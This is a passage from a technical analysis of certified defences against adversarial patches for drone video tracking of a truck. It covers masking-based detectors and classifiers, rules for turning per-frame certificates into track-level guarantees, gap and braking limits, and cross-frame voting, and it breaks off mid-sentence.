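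The weak part of DetectorGuard is its map. When Xiang and Mittal replaced the detector with a hypothetical one that makes no errors on clean images, certified recall on VOC for a far-patch covering 0.6% of the image rose only from 24.6% to 28.6%. DetectorGuard's main advantage is speed, since the second network takes about as long to run as the detector.

These results date from 2021 to 2023. A brief search for papers since June 2023 found no later certified detector for patches, though a longer search might. Median smoothing certifies detectors against small-norm noise but not against patches. So the best published starting point for a tracking guarantee is an over-patch rate of 10% to 23%. That rate was measured on photographs, most of which show objects much larger than they would appear in drone footage.

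### The cost at 30 frames per second

ObjectSeeker needs 4k masked passes and one unmasked pass for every frame. At k = 30 that is 121 passes per frame, or 3,630 per second of video at 30 frames per second.

Xiang and colleagues measured 770.6 milliseconds per image at k = 10 on one NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics processor, or about 19 milliseconds for each of the 41 passes. At that speed, k = 30 takes about 2.3 seconds per frame. Keeping up with live video would take nearly 70 of these processors if the work divided perfectly, but in their tests eight processors ran only 6.6 times as fast as one. Newer hardware will reduce the number of processors needed, though each frame will still require the same number of passes.

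Offline certification is much easier. The truck's claim rests on 1,000 clips of 300 frames, which one processor could certify in about eight days at 2.3 seconds per frame. The manufacturer can therefore compute p, but running the defence that p describes is difficult.

Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second by using eight processors, reducing k to 10 and shrinking the images from 1280 to 640 pixels. The shrinking lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but those figures come from VOC photographs and must be for far patches, given how low the over-patch rates are. Shrinking a 1920-pixel frame to 640 would reduce the truck from 100 by 50 pixels to 33 by 17. At k = 10, the vertical lines in the original frame would be 175 pixels apart and the horizontal lines 99, so the truck could easily lie between them. Every mask that covered the panel would then cover the whole truck,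 making certification impossible.

Even k = 30 is too coarse at 400 metres. The truck is 100 pixels long and 50 high, and under the claim the attacker gets a square 56 pixels wide, including the margin. At the truck's centre, the square covers the full height and leaves 22 pixels free at each end. A useful mask needs a vertical line in one of those free strips. With lines 62 pixels apart, about 39% of the truck's possible positions have no such line, and the loop fails there however good the detector is. On VOC, going beyond 30 lines brought almost no gain, but this truck fills only 0.24% of the frame.

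Concentrating the lines around the target would make better use of the same 121 passes. Thirty vertical lines in a window 300 pixels wide are about 10 pixels apart. The proof works for any fixed set of masks, so it still holds if the window is fixed. But if the tracker chooses the window, an attacker who has influenced earlier frames may have moved it, and the proof has to hold for every window the attacker could make the tracker choose.

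Closer lines only remove the avoidable failures. The detector must still recognise a truck from a strip between 12 and 22 pixels wide, which it will probably fail to do. Restricting where the panel may be would help more. If the manufacturer only claims protection against a panel at the rear edge of the roof, the front 52 pixels of the truck, more than half its length, are free of the panel. This narrower claim is worth less in principle, but it might be provable.

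The other way to save passes is to defend only some of the frames, which Xiang and Mittal suggest for video, as do Xiang and colleagues. Running ObjectSeeker on every tenth frame cuts the load to 363 masked and unmasked passes per second, plus 27 ordinary passes on the undefended frames. It also leaves nine frames without a proof between defended frames, and whether the track can tolerate that gap depends on R.

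### Certified classifiers for a cropped target

Most of the recent progress has been on classifiers, which are easier to certify than detectors. A tracking system could crop the area around the predicted position and use a certified classifier to check whether it shows a truck. Like an alert, the result gives the Kalman filter no position, but it could help decide whether a track is following the right kind of object.

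Most later methods build on PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a permitted patch appears, at least one mask covers it. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. At run time, the defence first applies each mask on its own. If the resulting labels differ, it takes each mask that gives a minority label and adds every possible second mask. It accepts the minority label only if none of the second masks changes it.

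If an image is certified, the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is added, the mask that covers it therefore yields the right label, and adding a second mask doesn't change that. A wrong label can't persist under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the right label. Certification requires checking every pair, and 36 masks form 630 pairs.

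*CertMask* replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch (this k is unrelated to the number of lines in ObjectSeeker). If the predicted labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

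The paper's four theorems are about where the masks go and how many there must be, but none of them proves that the vote returns the right label. Suppose k is 6, and the six copies whose masks cover the patch get the right label. If the attacker makes one other copy get the right label too and all the rest get the same wrong one, the right label appears seven times. The exact-count rule then doesn't apply, and the majority rule returns the wrong label. The attacker may not be able to do this to a real classifier, but a certificate has to rule it out. Until someone proves that the vote is safe, a manufacturer should not treat the 75.5% as a guarantee.

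The speed advantage is also limited by the number of masks required. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically, but the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for sixfold coverage of a 32-pixel patch with 48-pixel masks on an image 224 pixels wide.

HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, guarantees a warning instead of a correct label. It warns if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the image itself, or the same label with confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy that gets a wrong label has confidence below that threshold.

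This works because the masked copy that hides the patch is the same before and after the attack, so its label and confidence don't change. If the label is right, it differs from the attacker's wrong label, which triggers the warning. If the label is wrong, its confidence is low, which triggers the warning even if the label matches the attacker's. Older methods could certify an image only when all masked copies had the right label.

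The results on ImageNet with patches of about 2% are below. The methods use different underlying classifiers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | What a certificate promises | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, as *CertMask* reports it | The right label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| *CertMask* | The right label, if the vote is safe | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Plain check that all masked copies agree | A warning if the label is wrong | 82.5% | 69.3% |
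| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | A warning if the label is wrong | 82.5% | 82.0% |

HiCert's 82.0% certified accuracy is nearly the highest its classifier allows, but at this threshold it also raises false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly, compared with 16.0% for the plain agreement check. If these rates held for video frames, HiCert would raise about 15 false alerts per second and the plain check about five. A threshold of 0.5 gives 77.9% certified accuracy with 25.6% false alerts, which is still far too many for a frame-by-frame alarm.

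None of these figures applies directly to the truck, because cropping enlarges the patch relative to the image. In a crop of 120 by 120 pixels around the truck, the 56-pixel square panel takes up 22% of the area, about ten times the share in the table. A wider crop reduces the panel's share but shrinks the truck by the same proportion. *CertMask* reports that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to nearly zero as patches approach 130 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the tight crop to that size would make the panel about 105 pixels wide. The classifiers' scores look much better than ObjectSeeker's over-patch rates largely because the classifiers' test is easier.

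### When the frame may already contain the patch

All the rates so far start from clean, labelled images, but the operator's frame already has the panel in it.

PatchCleanser's condition fails here because it needs the true label, which isn't available. The natural substitute is the classifier's answer on the image as received, so the check becomes whether every pair of masks gives that same answer. If the patch has fooled the classifier, that answer is wrong, while the copy with the patch masked gives the right one. The check therefore fails in exactly the cases where the operator most needs to know that the recovered label is sound.

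Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in *MRCert* by treating the two possibilities separately. The system first checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, the system returns that answer, and certifies it if it also stays the same under every set of three masks. If some pair changes the answer, the system looks for a single mask under which the answer stays the same when any two more masks are added. That mask has presumably removed a working patch, so the system returns the answer given with that mask, and certifies it if it also stays the same when any three more are added.

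The extra masks account for another patch anywhere in the image. Restoring the clean pixels counts as such a patch, so if no such patch can change the answer, the clean image must have the same answer.

The certificate holds only if the received image differs from a clean one by at most one patch of the stated size. It guarantees only the label that the defended system would have given the clean image, so if the system would have labeled the clean image of the truck "bus", the certificate is for "bus".

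After a real attack on 500 ImageNet images, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of the successfully attacked images with a 16-pixel patch and 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. Zhou and colleagues also used clean images to calculate how often a certificate is guaranteed for the image and every patched version of it. This guarantee requires the right answer under every set of four masks, and it held for 38.7% of ImageNet images at 16 pixels and 15.6% at 32. On ImageNette, a subset with only ten well-separated classes, the figures were 87.4% and 66.7%, which may be closer to the results for a system that only has to tell trucks from a few other things.

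The method is slow. It took 34 hours to process the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

For detectors, a similar check follows from the proof by Xiang and colleagues, although they don't propose it. The system would run ObjectSeeker's certification loop on the frame the camera delivered, using the tracker's predicted box in place of the true one. If the loop succeeds for every permitted region, it has succeeded for the region where the panel really is. The detector has then found a truck in a copy with the panel blanked out, so the panel cannot have caused that detection. This proves that the real scene contains something the detector identifies as a truck at that place, but not that it is the same truck as before. The check adds almost no computation because ObjectSeeker has already processed all the masked copies.

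Its weakness is that the loop also has to succeed for regions where the panel isn't. Suppose the panel covers the front of the truck from top to bottom, and hides the truck in every copy where the panel is visible. The loop also has to cover the possibility of a patch at the rear. A mask over the rear either leaves the panel visible, so the detector finds nothing, or covers the front as well, so there is no truck left to find. A panel that works well will therefore usually block the certificate, much as Zhou and colleagues proved for the older classifier defences. The frames that pass will mostly be those in which the panel is failing anyway.

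If an operator can see the panel and marks its position on the truck, the list of permitted regions shrinks to one, and the loop only needs masks that cover that panel. The check is then much easier to pass, but it no longer accounts for a second, unnoticed patch.

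## Turning certified frames into a certified track

A certified detector's guarantee covers one frame, but a tracker uses many frames to create and delete tracks. The manufacturer therefore needs a rule that turns a list of certified frames into a statement about the track. The rule below is derived from how trackers count hits and misses and is not a published theorem.

### The composition rule

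A frame is certified and matched if, whatever the attacker does within the threat model, the detector outputs a box for the truck in that frame and association assigns the box to the truck's track. For each track the tracker keeps a count of misses:

cₜ = 0 if a detection matches the track in frame t, and cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + 1 if none does.

It deletes the track when c reaches R. This gives the rule:

**If every block of R consecutive frames contains a certified and matched frame, no attack in the threat model can make the tracker delete the track.**

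Suppose an attack causes a deletion, and let t be the first frame where this happens. The count can only have reached R if no detection matched the track in frames t − R + 1 to t. But those are R consecutive frames, so at least one of them is certified and matched. The track still existed in that frame, so the count went back to zero there and could not have reached R by frame t. The argument involves no probabilities, and it covers the free-patch attacker because it doesn't restrict how the patch changes between frames.

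Equivalently, at most R − 1 consecutive frames may fail to be both certified and matched, which is 59 frames for R = 60. The exact limit depends on one comparison in the code. Adžemović's pseudocode for SORT deletes a track as soon as its count equals the limit. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* (2021) instead describes the same setting as the number of frames SORT keeps an unmatched track, which would allow one more miss. The difference hardly matters at R = 60, but at SORT's default of 1 it determines whether the track survives a single missed frame or needs a certificate in every frame.

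Similarly, the tracker is sure to create a track if H consecutive frames are certified and matched. The first matches are the hardest because a new track has no velocity yet. SORT, as described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, sets it to zero, so it compares the second detection with the vehicle's position one frame earlier. A vehicle 5 metres long moving at 30 metres per second past a fixed camera travels 1 metre between frames at 30 frames per second, and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.67. At 10 frames per second it travels 3 metres and the IoU is 0.25, below the usual minimum of 0.3, so SORT would never start the track even if every frame were certified.

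The "matched" condition is the difficult part of both rules. A certificate for frame t holds regardless of what the patch did in earlier frames, but the match also depends on the tracker's prediction, which the patch can distort through earlier frames. Frame t alone is therefore not enough to show that it is both certified and matched.

### Trackers that count hits in a window

Many trackers allow a miss while confirming a track. The classical radar rule, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls M/N logic, confirms a track after M hits in the last N frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a simulated radar and gives hit, hit, miss, hit as a pattern that can start a track.

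The composition rule now guarantees confirmation once any N consecutive frames include M that are certified and matched, provided the tracker hasn't already discarded the tentative track. Some designs add stages. In the university lecture slides *Target Tracking*, Orguner works through a version that needs hits in the first two scans and then in two of the next three. A guarantee for that tracker needs certified frames in the same pattern.

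Some trackers also use a window for deletion. MathWorks' *trackHistoryLogic*, a component of radar-tracking software, deletes a track after at least M_d misses in the last N_d updates. To prevent deletion, every block of N_d frames must contain at least N_d − M_d + 1 that are certified and matched. If M_d and N_d both equal R, this is the original rule. Otherwise, several short gaps can together cause deletion. For example, if a tracker deletes after 15 misses in 20 frames, each block of 20 needs six certified frames. If the manufacturer can certify only every fourth frame, each block has five, and an attack could delete the track although no gap is longer than three frames. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses windows both to accept tracks and to keep them, with a lower threshold for keeping them.

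Score-based trackers are harder to certify. In the version that Orguner describes, each hit adds to a track's score by an amount that depends on how well the detection fits the prediction, and each miss subtracts a fixed amount. The tracker deletes the track when its score falls too far below its past maximum, for example by the equivalent of five misses. A certified frame then restores only part of the lost score. If a certified hit adds no more than one miss subtracts, and two frames in three are uncertified, an attack could delete the track within about half a second at 30 frames per second. The proof also needs a lower limit on how much each certified hit adds, and therefore on how well the certified box fits the prediction.

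### Why average certified recall is the wrong number

Suppose a manufacturer can certify 30% of frames and R is 60. Certified recall is 30% whether or not frames are independent, but the probability that 60 given consecutive frames are all uncertified is 0.7⁶⁰, or about 5 in 10 billion, if they are independent, and 0.7 if they are always either all certified or all uncertified.

A simple model covers the range between them. It keeps 70% of frames uncertified on average and gives each gap the same chance of ending at every frame, so the average gap length is the only parameter that varies.

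| Average length of an uncertified gap | Probability that 60 given frames are all uncertified |
|---|---|
| 3.3 frames (independent frames) | 0.00000005% |
| 10 frames | 0.14% |
| 30 frames | 9.5% |
| 60 frames | 26% |
| 300 frames | 57% |
| Gaps never end | 70% |

A persistent patch makes the cases towards the bottom of this table more likely. Whether the proof succeeds depends mostly on the target's size, how much of it the patch covers and what the detector can recognise in the rest, and none of these changes much in a thirtieth of a second. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against over-patches depends especially strongly on the object's size. A truck too small to certify in one frame will usually be too small in the next.

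The masks can cause long gaps. At 400 metres, ObjectSeeker's default lines make the truck impossible to certify in stretches about 24 pixels wide, which repeat every 62 pixels. If the truck drifts across the image at one pixel per frame, each stretch produces a gap of 24 frames. At 0.4 pixels per frame the gap is 60 frames, enough to delete the track at R = 60. Drift this slow is normal because a drone following a truck is meant to keep it still in the image, and the truck could stay in one of these stretches for as long as the drone follows it well.

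The defence can remedy this particular cause by shifting all the vertical lines by 31 pixels in every other frame, so that the bad stretches in one frame fall on good positions in the next. Two consecutive frames then can't both fail for this reason unless the truck moves seven pixels or more between them. The per-frame proof still holds because the schedule is fixed in advance, and the number of detector passes stays the same. Certified recall, averaged over all positions, would not change. Shifting the lines doesn't help if the detector can't recognise a truck from a narrow strip.

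### The longest uncertified gap

A better figure to report is the longest uncertified gap in each labelled clip, meaning the longest run of frames without a proof. *nuScenes* (2019), a driving dataset with its own tracking benchmark, introduced the equivalent measure for ordinary tracking. Its "longest gap duration" is the longest period in which a tracker loses an object, and it was introduced because several short interruptions may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. If the tracker never finds the object, the gap is the object's whole time in the data.

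The table compares three 300-frame clips, each with 90 certified frames, to show how much the average leaves out. It assumes that every certified frame is also matched.

| Where the 90 certified frames fall | Longest gap | Deletion ruled out at R = 60? | Deletion ruled out at R = 5? | Start guaranteed at H = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, three in every ten | 3 frames | Yes | Yes | No |
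| Five blocks of 18 | 42 frames | Yes | No | Yes |
| One block at the end | 210 frames | No | No | Yes |

Although the first clip is the safest for keeping a track, it is the worst for starting one because it never has six certified frames in a row. If frames were independent and 30% were certified, the first run of six would take about 65 seconds on average. A tracker with 3-of-10 confirmation would be sure to start a track in the first clip within ten frames. The manufacturer should therefore also report the time to a guaranteed start. *nuScenes* also has a counterpart for this metric, the time until the tracker first finds an object.

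To measure the gap, the manufacturer runs the certification loop on every frame of the clean clip, with the patch's size set by the truck's range, and records the longest run of failures. If a gap reaches the end of the clip, its recorded length is a lower bound. *nuScenes* averages its gaps over all objects. That is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a guarantee, because one clip with a 200-frame gap and nine clips with no gap average only 20 frames. The operator needs the share of clips in which the longest gap is short enough for the tracker.

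### A certified box may be too large to match

The IoA that ObjectSeeker certifies can be several hundred times the IoU that SORT uses for matching. If a 1920 by 1080 frame contains a target of 6,000 pixels, slightly larger than the truck at 400 metres, a box around the whole frame has an IoA of 1 because it contains the whole target. Its IoU is 6,000 / 2,073,600, or about 0.003, which is a hundredth of what association requires.

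Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix. They also show that, under IoA, a recovery certificate guarantees no more than an alert does. A defence that can only raise alerts could meet the IoA criterion for recovery by replacing each alert with image-sized boxes, one for every class of object. ObjectSeeker's boxes are usually far better than that, but its certificate doesn't guarantee that they will be. A tracker therefore gets no guaranteed position from either kind of certificate.

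ObjectSeeker's merging step widens the gap between the two measures. Merging never lowers IoA, so the proof by Xiang and colleagues is unaffected. But if the patch is still visible in a masked copy and produces a huge box there, the good box can be merged into the huge one, and the result may be useless for association.

ObjectSeeker's stricter version, which certifies IoU but only against far-patches, separates masked boxes that lie well away from the mask from those that touch it or come close, and filters the distant ones by IoU. If A is the part of the true box that the masked box misses, B is the part they share and C is the part of the masked box outside the true box, the guaranteed IoU is

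(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C), with τ = 0.8.

On COCO, this version certifies an IoU of 0.5 for 37.8% of objects. It doesn't extend to the truck's panel, because a mask that hides the panel also covers part of the truck, and the detector often draws a box around only the part still visible. Xiang and colleagues call IoU certificates for close-patches and over-patches significantly more challenging.

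The truck shows how hard they are. When it is 400 metres away with the patch at its centre, a tight box around one of the 22-pixel free ends has an IoU of 0.22 with the true box, so association would reject it even if the tracker had predicted the truck's position exactly. The detector may output a full-length box from one end alone, and the certification loop would record that, but nothing ensures it. If the manufacturer only claims protection against a panel at the rear edge of the roof, the free part is 52 pixels long. The formula then guarantees an IoU of up to 0.42, provided that the defence also applies the stricter filter to partial boxes. Xiang and colleagues chose not to apply it to them because that filter removes too few duplicates.

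Even a good IoU with the true box does not guarantee a match, because association compares the detection with the prediction. A known property of IoU connects the three boxes: 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going from prediction to detection directly is never longer than going by way of the truth. It follows that

IoU(prediction, detection) ≥ IoU(prediction, truth) + IoU(truth, detection) − 1.

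With a certified IoU of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.3 for association, the prediction must therefore have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the true box. For a box 100 pixels long moving lengthwise, the prediction can be off by 11 pixels. With the certified IoU of 0.42 from the rear-edge panel, it can be off by about six pixels.

Association also involves choosing between boxes, so the tracker may assign the track to a fabricated box or a neighbouring vehicle's box even when the certified box overlaps enough. The calculations below exclude this risk by assuming that the truck's own box is the only candidate.

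### How far a vehicle can stray during a gap

During a gap the tracker predicts that the vehicle will keep its last speed. Suppose a car 5 metres long, which is also the truck's length, brakes at 5 metres per second squared just after its last matched detection. After t seconds the prediction is too far forward by

d = ½ × 5 × t² = 2.5t² metres.

The two boxes are the same size and differ in position only along the road, so their IoU is (5 − d) / (5 + d). It falls below 0.3 when d passes 2.69 metres, after about 1.04 seconds. At 30 frames per second, a detection in the 31st frame can still match, but one in the 32nd can't. The longest usable gap is therefore 30 frames, about half of what R = 60 seems to allow. The tracker keeps the old track for almost another second, but the car's detections no longer match it and start a new track with a new identity.

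The car's initial speed does not matter as long as it was going faster than about 5.2 metres per second, so that it hasn't stopped by then. For a vehicle of length L that brakes at a, with a minimum IoU of m, the time limit is

t = √(2L(1 − m) / (a(1 + m))).

The next table applies this formula to a vehicle 5 metres long. In the last row the certified box has an IoU of only 0.5 with the true box, so the prediction has to be closer.

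| Braking | Minimum IoU for association | Time limit | Longest usable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.3 | 1.64 s | 48 frames |
| 5 m/s² | 0.3 | 1.04 s | 30 frames |
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 | 0.82 s | 23 frames |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 | 0.82 s | 23 frames |
| 5 m/s², loose certified box | 0.3 | 0.47 s | 13 frames |

These limits assume that the tracker knew the car's speed exactly when the gap began. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the error when it doesn't. If each position has a random error of σ pixels and the speed comes from two consecutive frames, the standard deviation of the predicted position after T missed frames is √2 × T × σ. The paper concludes that ten missed frames can shift a prediction by as much as the size of a 50-pixel-wide pedestrian. That seems too pessimistic, since the formula gives 14 pixels when σ is one pixel, and a Kalman filter that has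 averaged over many frames should do better. But even a small speed error matters. At 400 metres, where the 2.69-metre limit is 54 pixels, overestimating the truck's speed by one pixel per frame brings the last possible match forward from the 31st frame to the 23rd.

Camera movement can use up the allowance faster than braking. With the focal length of 8,000 pixels from the truck example, a rotation of 0.4 degrees moves the whole image by about 56 pixels. SORT's motion model doesn't account for camera movement, so a slight pan during a gap could break the match with a truck that never changed speed. The review by Bashar and colleagues includes trackers that compensate for camera motion. A drone would need similar compensation, and the claim would have to state a limit on the error left after it.

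An isolated certified frame also resets the miss count to zero without giving the tracker the car's current speed. Suppose the car keeps braking and the only detections come T seconds apart. At best, the tracker knows the average speed over the last gap, which is too high by aT/2. Over the next gap, this adds aT²/2 to the error from further braking, so the total is aT², twice as much as before. The limit for the 5-metre car drops to 0.73 seconds, or a gap of 21 frames. Cao and colleagues observed the same kind of failure without an attacker. SORT often finds an object after a gap and soon loses it again. To correct this, they rerun the filter along an assumed path between the last detection before the gap and the new one. This repairs much of the accumulated error, but the path can't show how hard the car is braking now.

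### What trackers do when detections stop

Jia and colleagues saw this effect in their attack tests. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded in up to about 25% of cases before it had lasted R frames, because the vehicle had changed direction while hidden and its box no longer lined up with the prediction when it reappeared.

*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on natural gaps in detection, giving each the same LiDAR detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot. Each gap followed at least half a second of steady detection. A tracker succeeded if it kept reporting the same identity throughout the gap, with a box whose IoU with the true box was at least 0.3. After one second, the best tracker had succeeded in 45.4% of cases and the next in 37.0%, while the other five were below 1%. A version given the true identities and movements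 succeeded in 86.8%, which suggests that most of the loss came from motion prediction and association.

These results are worse than they would be for the claim about the truck, because that claim doesn't require a correct position during the gap. Several trackers stop reporting an object early but keep it in memory. After gaps of about 1.5 seconds, four of the seven trackers gave the returning pedestrian the old identity in 41.9% to 69.8% of cases, and the other three did so in fewer than 5%. Pedestrians also change direction more abruptly than trucks, and LiDAR trackers work in three dimensions. But there was no attacker, and even the best tracker lost the identity in about 30% of cases.

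One design in that comparison keeps reporting an unseen object for 0.5 to 2 seconds, depending on how accurate its recent predictions were. A patch that makes the boxes jitter before a gap could shorten this period towards the minimum. If a tracker sets R this way, the composition rule has to use the lowest value, which here would be 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

A looser match would lengthen the usable gap. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* reports that SORT improved on crowded scenes with a lower minimum IoU and a longer wait before deletion, because small boxes overlap less from frame to frame. Distant trucks have small boxes too. Many radar trackers accept detections from a larger area the longer a target has been missing. Both changes would also let in more wrong boxes, so a manufacturer can't choose these settings from the gap calculation alone.

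At current certification rates, the shorter limit makes a large difference. On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certifies 10.3% of objects against over-patches. If every certified box were good enough to match and frames were independent, which is the favourable assumption, only about 4% of ten-second clips would contain a gap of 60 frames. Gaps of 31 frames or more, long enough to lose the braking car, would occur about once per clip on average.

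The limit also determines how often a system has to run the defence. If ObjectSeeker processes every tenth frame, R = 60 alone would allow five failures in a row, since they leave a gap of 59 frames. The 30-frame limit allows two. But defended frames that are ten apart are isolated by design, so while the vehicle keeps braking, the 21-frame limit applies and allows only one failure.

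## Voting and pooling evidence across frames

A tracker receives hundreds of images of the same truck and can pool its outputs across them. Pooling works well against random errors if the system gets most frames right, but it may not replace a separate proof for every frame when the attacker uses a patch. It adds a guarantee against a patch only if there are frames the attacker cannot affect, and a panel on the truck's roof may affect every frame.

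### What a majority vote guarantees

Suppose a certified classifier labels a crop around the predicted position in each of the last n frames, and the system reports the label given by more than half of the frames. In m of those frames, the label "truck" is certified, so the patch cannot change it. If m is more than n/2, "truck" wins the vote under every attack in the threat model. If m is n/2 or less, the certificates don't rule out an attack that changes the label in all the other frames, which would leave "truck" without a majority.

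This vote certificate turns proofs about individual frames into a statement about the track's label, regardless of where the uncertified frames fall in the window. But it doesn't certify any additional frames, and a vote over 31 frames needs 16 certified ones. If the panel defeats the proof in every frame, there are no certified frames to count, however long the window is.

The system can use a threshold other than a majority. If it reports "truck" whenever it detects one in at least q of the n frames, then q frames certified as "truck" are enough to protect the label. With q = 1 and n = R, this is the same condition as the composition rule for track deletion. But with a low threshold, an attacker needs to change the predictions in only q frames to make an empty road count as a truck, and ruling this out requires n − q + 1 frames certified as empty. With n = 31, a threshold of q = 4 requires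 4 certified frames for a clip of a truck and 28 for a clip of an empty road, while a majority threshold of q = 16 requires 16 for either clip.

At current certification rates, it is hard to certify a majority of frames. The table gives the probability that at least 16 of 31 frames are certified. Its last row uses ObjectSeeker's over-patch rate on KITTI, as if the detector's outputs were the labels in the vote.

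| Share of frames certified | If frames are independent | If all 31 frames are certified or none is |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 60% |
| 40% | 13% | 40% |
| 10.3% | 0.000001% | 10.3% |

Treating frames as independent gave a better result for track deletion, because one certified frame in each block was enough. For voting, it gives a better result only when more than half of the frames are certified. Below that, a manufacturer does better if the certified frames come in long runs, but this is also when the longest uncertified gap is worst.

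Counting certified frames may underestimate how robust voting makes a system against a printed panel. Suppose a window has three frames, and for each of them some pattern exists that would fool the classifier, but no single pattern fools two of them. None of the frames is certified, yet an attacker with a fixed panel can never win the vote. To prove this extra robustness, the manufacturer would have to reason about one pattern under many viewing conditions at once, which needs a more accurate camera model than those Yuan and Zhang tested.

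The vote is also slow to change. If the track jumps to another kind of vehicle, a majority over 300 frames keeps the old label for about five seconds. The vote also protects only the label. For a number, such as the truck's length, the equivalent is the median, which is certain to lie in an acceptable range if more than half of the measurements are. ObjectSeeker's loose certified boxes don't provide such a range.

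### Frames in which the panel cannot act

The strongest argument for voting is that a physical adversarial panel rarely works all the time. Glare can wash out the print, a tree can cover it, the truck carrying it can turn, or a switchable patch can be off. Jia and colleagues relied on such lapses to argue that the hiding attacks of 2019 could not delete a track.

There is some physical evidence that patches are weaker in some frames than in others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) filmed 30 types of printed patch with a phone. Average precision for detecting people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres, and the patches also lost strength in brighter light. Defended detectors scored 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of face-on than at other angles. An ordinary vote across frames would benefit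 from all the frames in which the patch is weaker.

A proof can use frames in which the panel is out of view, because the camera then records the clean frame and the system only has to be right without an attack. To use these frames, the manufacturer needs a limit on k, the number of frames in which the panel is visible. If this particular panel is visible in a frame but fails, that failure doesn't help the proof, since a better pattern might have succeeded.

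Geometry sometimes limits how many frames can show the patch. If the patch is a vertical panel on the side of a parked truck, a drone that circles the truck at a constant speed sees it for only half of the circle. A majority vote needs slightly more than half of the frames, and the extra ones could come from views in which the panel is nearly edge-on. Within 10 degrees of edge-on, a panel 2 metres wide looks less than 35 centimetres wide, so the per-frame proof is more likely to succeed. But at a radius of 400 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the full circle takes a little over two minutes. In ten seconds the view changes by only 29 degrees, so the panel may stay in sight throughout. If the panel is on the roof, a drone overhead sees it in every frame.

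The other causes give no reliable limit. The number of trees depends on the road, and in the free-patch model the attacker still controls the pixels during glare. The attacker also chooses when a switched patch is off.

### Sampling frames when the attacker can alter only k

Given a trustworthy limit on k, random sampling can certify classifiers that need several frames at once, for example to use motion. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed the mathematics for pixels. Its defence keeps a few random pixels of an image, blanks out the rest, classifies the result, and returns the most common answer over many samples. The same argument works with frames in place of pixels.

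Let the window have n frames, of which the attacker can alter any k, and let each sample contain s frames. The probability that a sample avoids every altered frame is

C(n − k, s) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Call the remaining probability Δ. A sample that avoids the altered frames is identical in the clean and the attacked video, so the classifier gives it the same label in both. The attack can therefore raise or lower the share of samples with any given label by at most Δ. If the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than 2Δ, it must stay ahead.

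For n = 30, k = 3 and s = 3, 2,925 of the 4,060 possible samples avoid the altered frames, so a random sample avoids them with probability 0.72. Δ is then 0.28, so the lead must exceed 0.56. With only two labels, "truck" must win at least 78% of the samples.

Larger samples show the classifier more motion but are more likely to include an altered frame:

| Frames per sample (s) | Probability of avoiding 3 altered frames in 30 | Lead needed | Most altered frames any lead can withstand |
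|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | Impossible | 1 |

The first row is an ordinary vote over single frames, which tolerates the largest number of altered frames. Sampling several frames is worthwhile only if the classifier needs them.

This certificate has two advantages over the masking defences. It covers any change within a frame, including blur or a change of exposure, provided that no more than k frames are affected. The inequality also holds in both directions, so if the lead in the received video exceeds 2Δ, the clean video must have the same leading label. The system can therefore issue the certificate in the field without knowing which frames the attacker altered.

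Levine and Feizi estimate the shares from random samples, so their guarantee holds only with high probability. A system could remove that uncertainty by running all 4,060 possible samples. One decision per second would take 4,060 passes, slightly more than ObjectSeeker needs for a second of video, though each pass would run a small classifier on cropped frames.

The published tests are all on still images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the images against any change to 8 of their 784 pixels. The classifier was about 97% accurate with 45 random pixels, but only 32% accurate with five. Consecutive frames repeat far more information than scattered pixels, so a classifier may work with a small sample of frames, but this would need to be tested.

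For the truck's panel, k is 30. Every sample includes an altered frame, so Δ is 1 and the lead would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a tighter guarantee for the same sampling scheme, but a better proof can't help here because an attacker who may replace all 30 frames could submit a video of an empty road.

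### A bound on average performance

The sliding-window theorem of Kumar and colleagues does allow changes to every frame, within the average budget ε. The theorem covers any model that reads the last w items of a stream. The system adds random noise to the input, then runs the model as usual. Each prediction gets a score between 0 and 1. If Z is the expected average score on the clean stream and Z_ε is the lowest that the attacker can force, then

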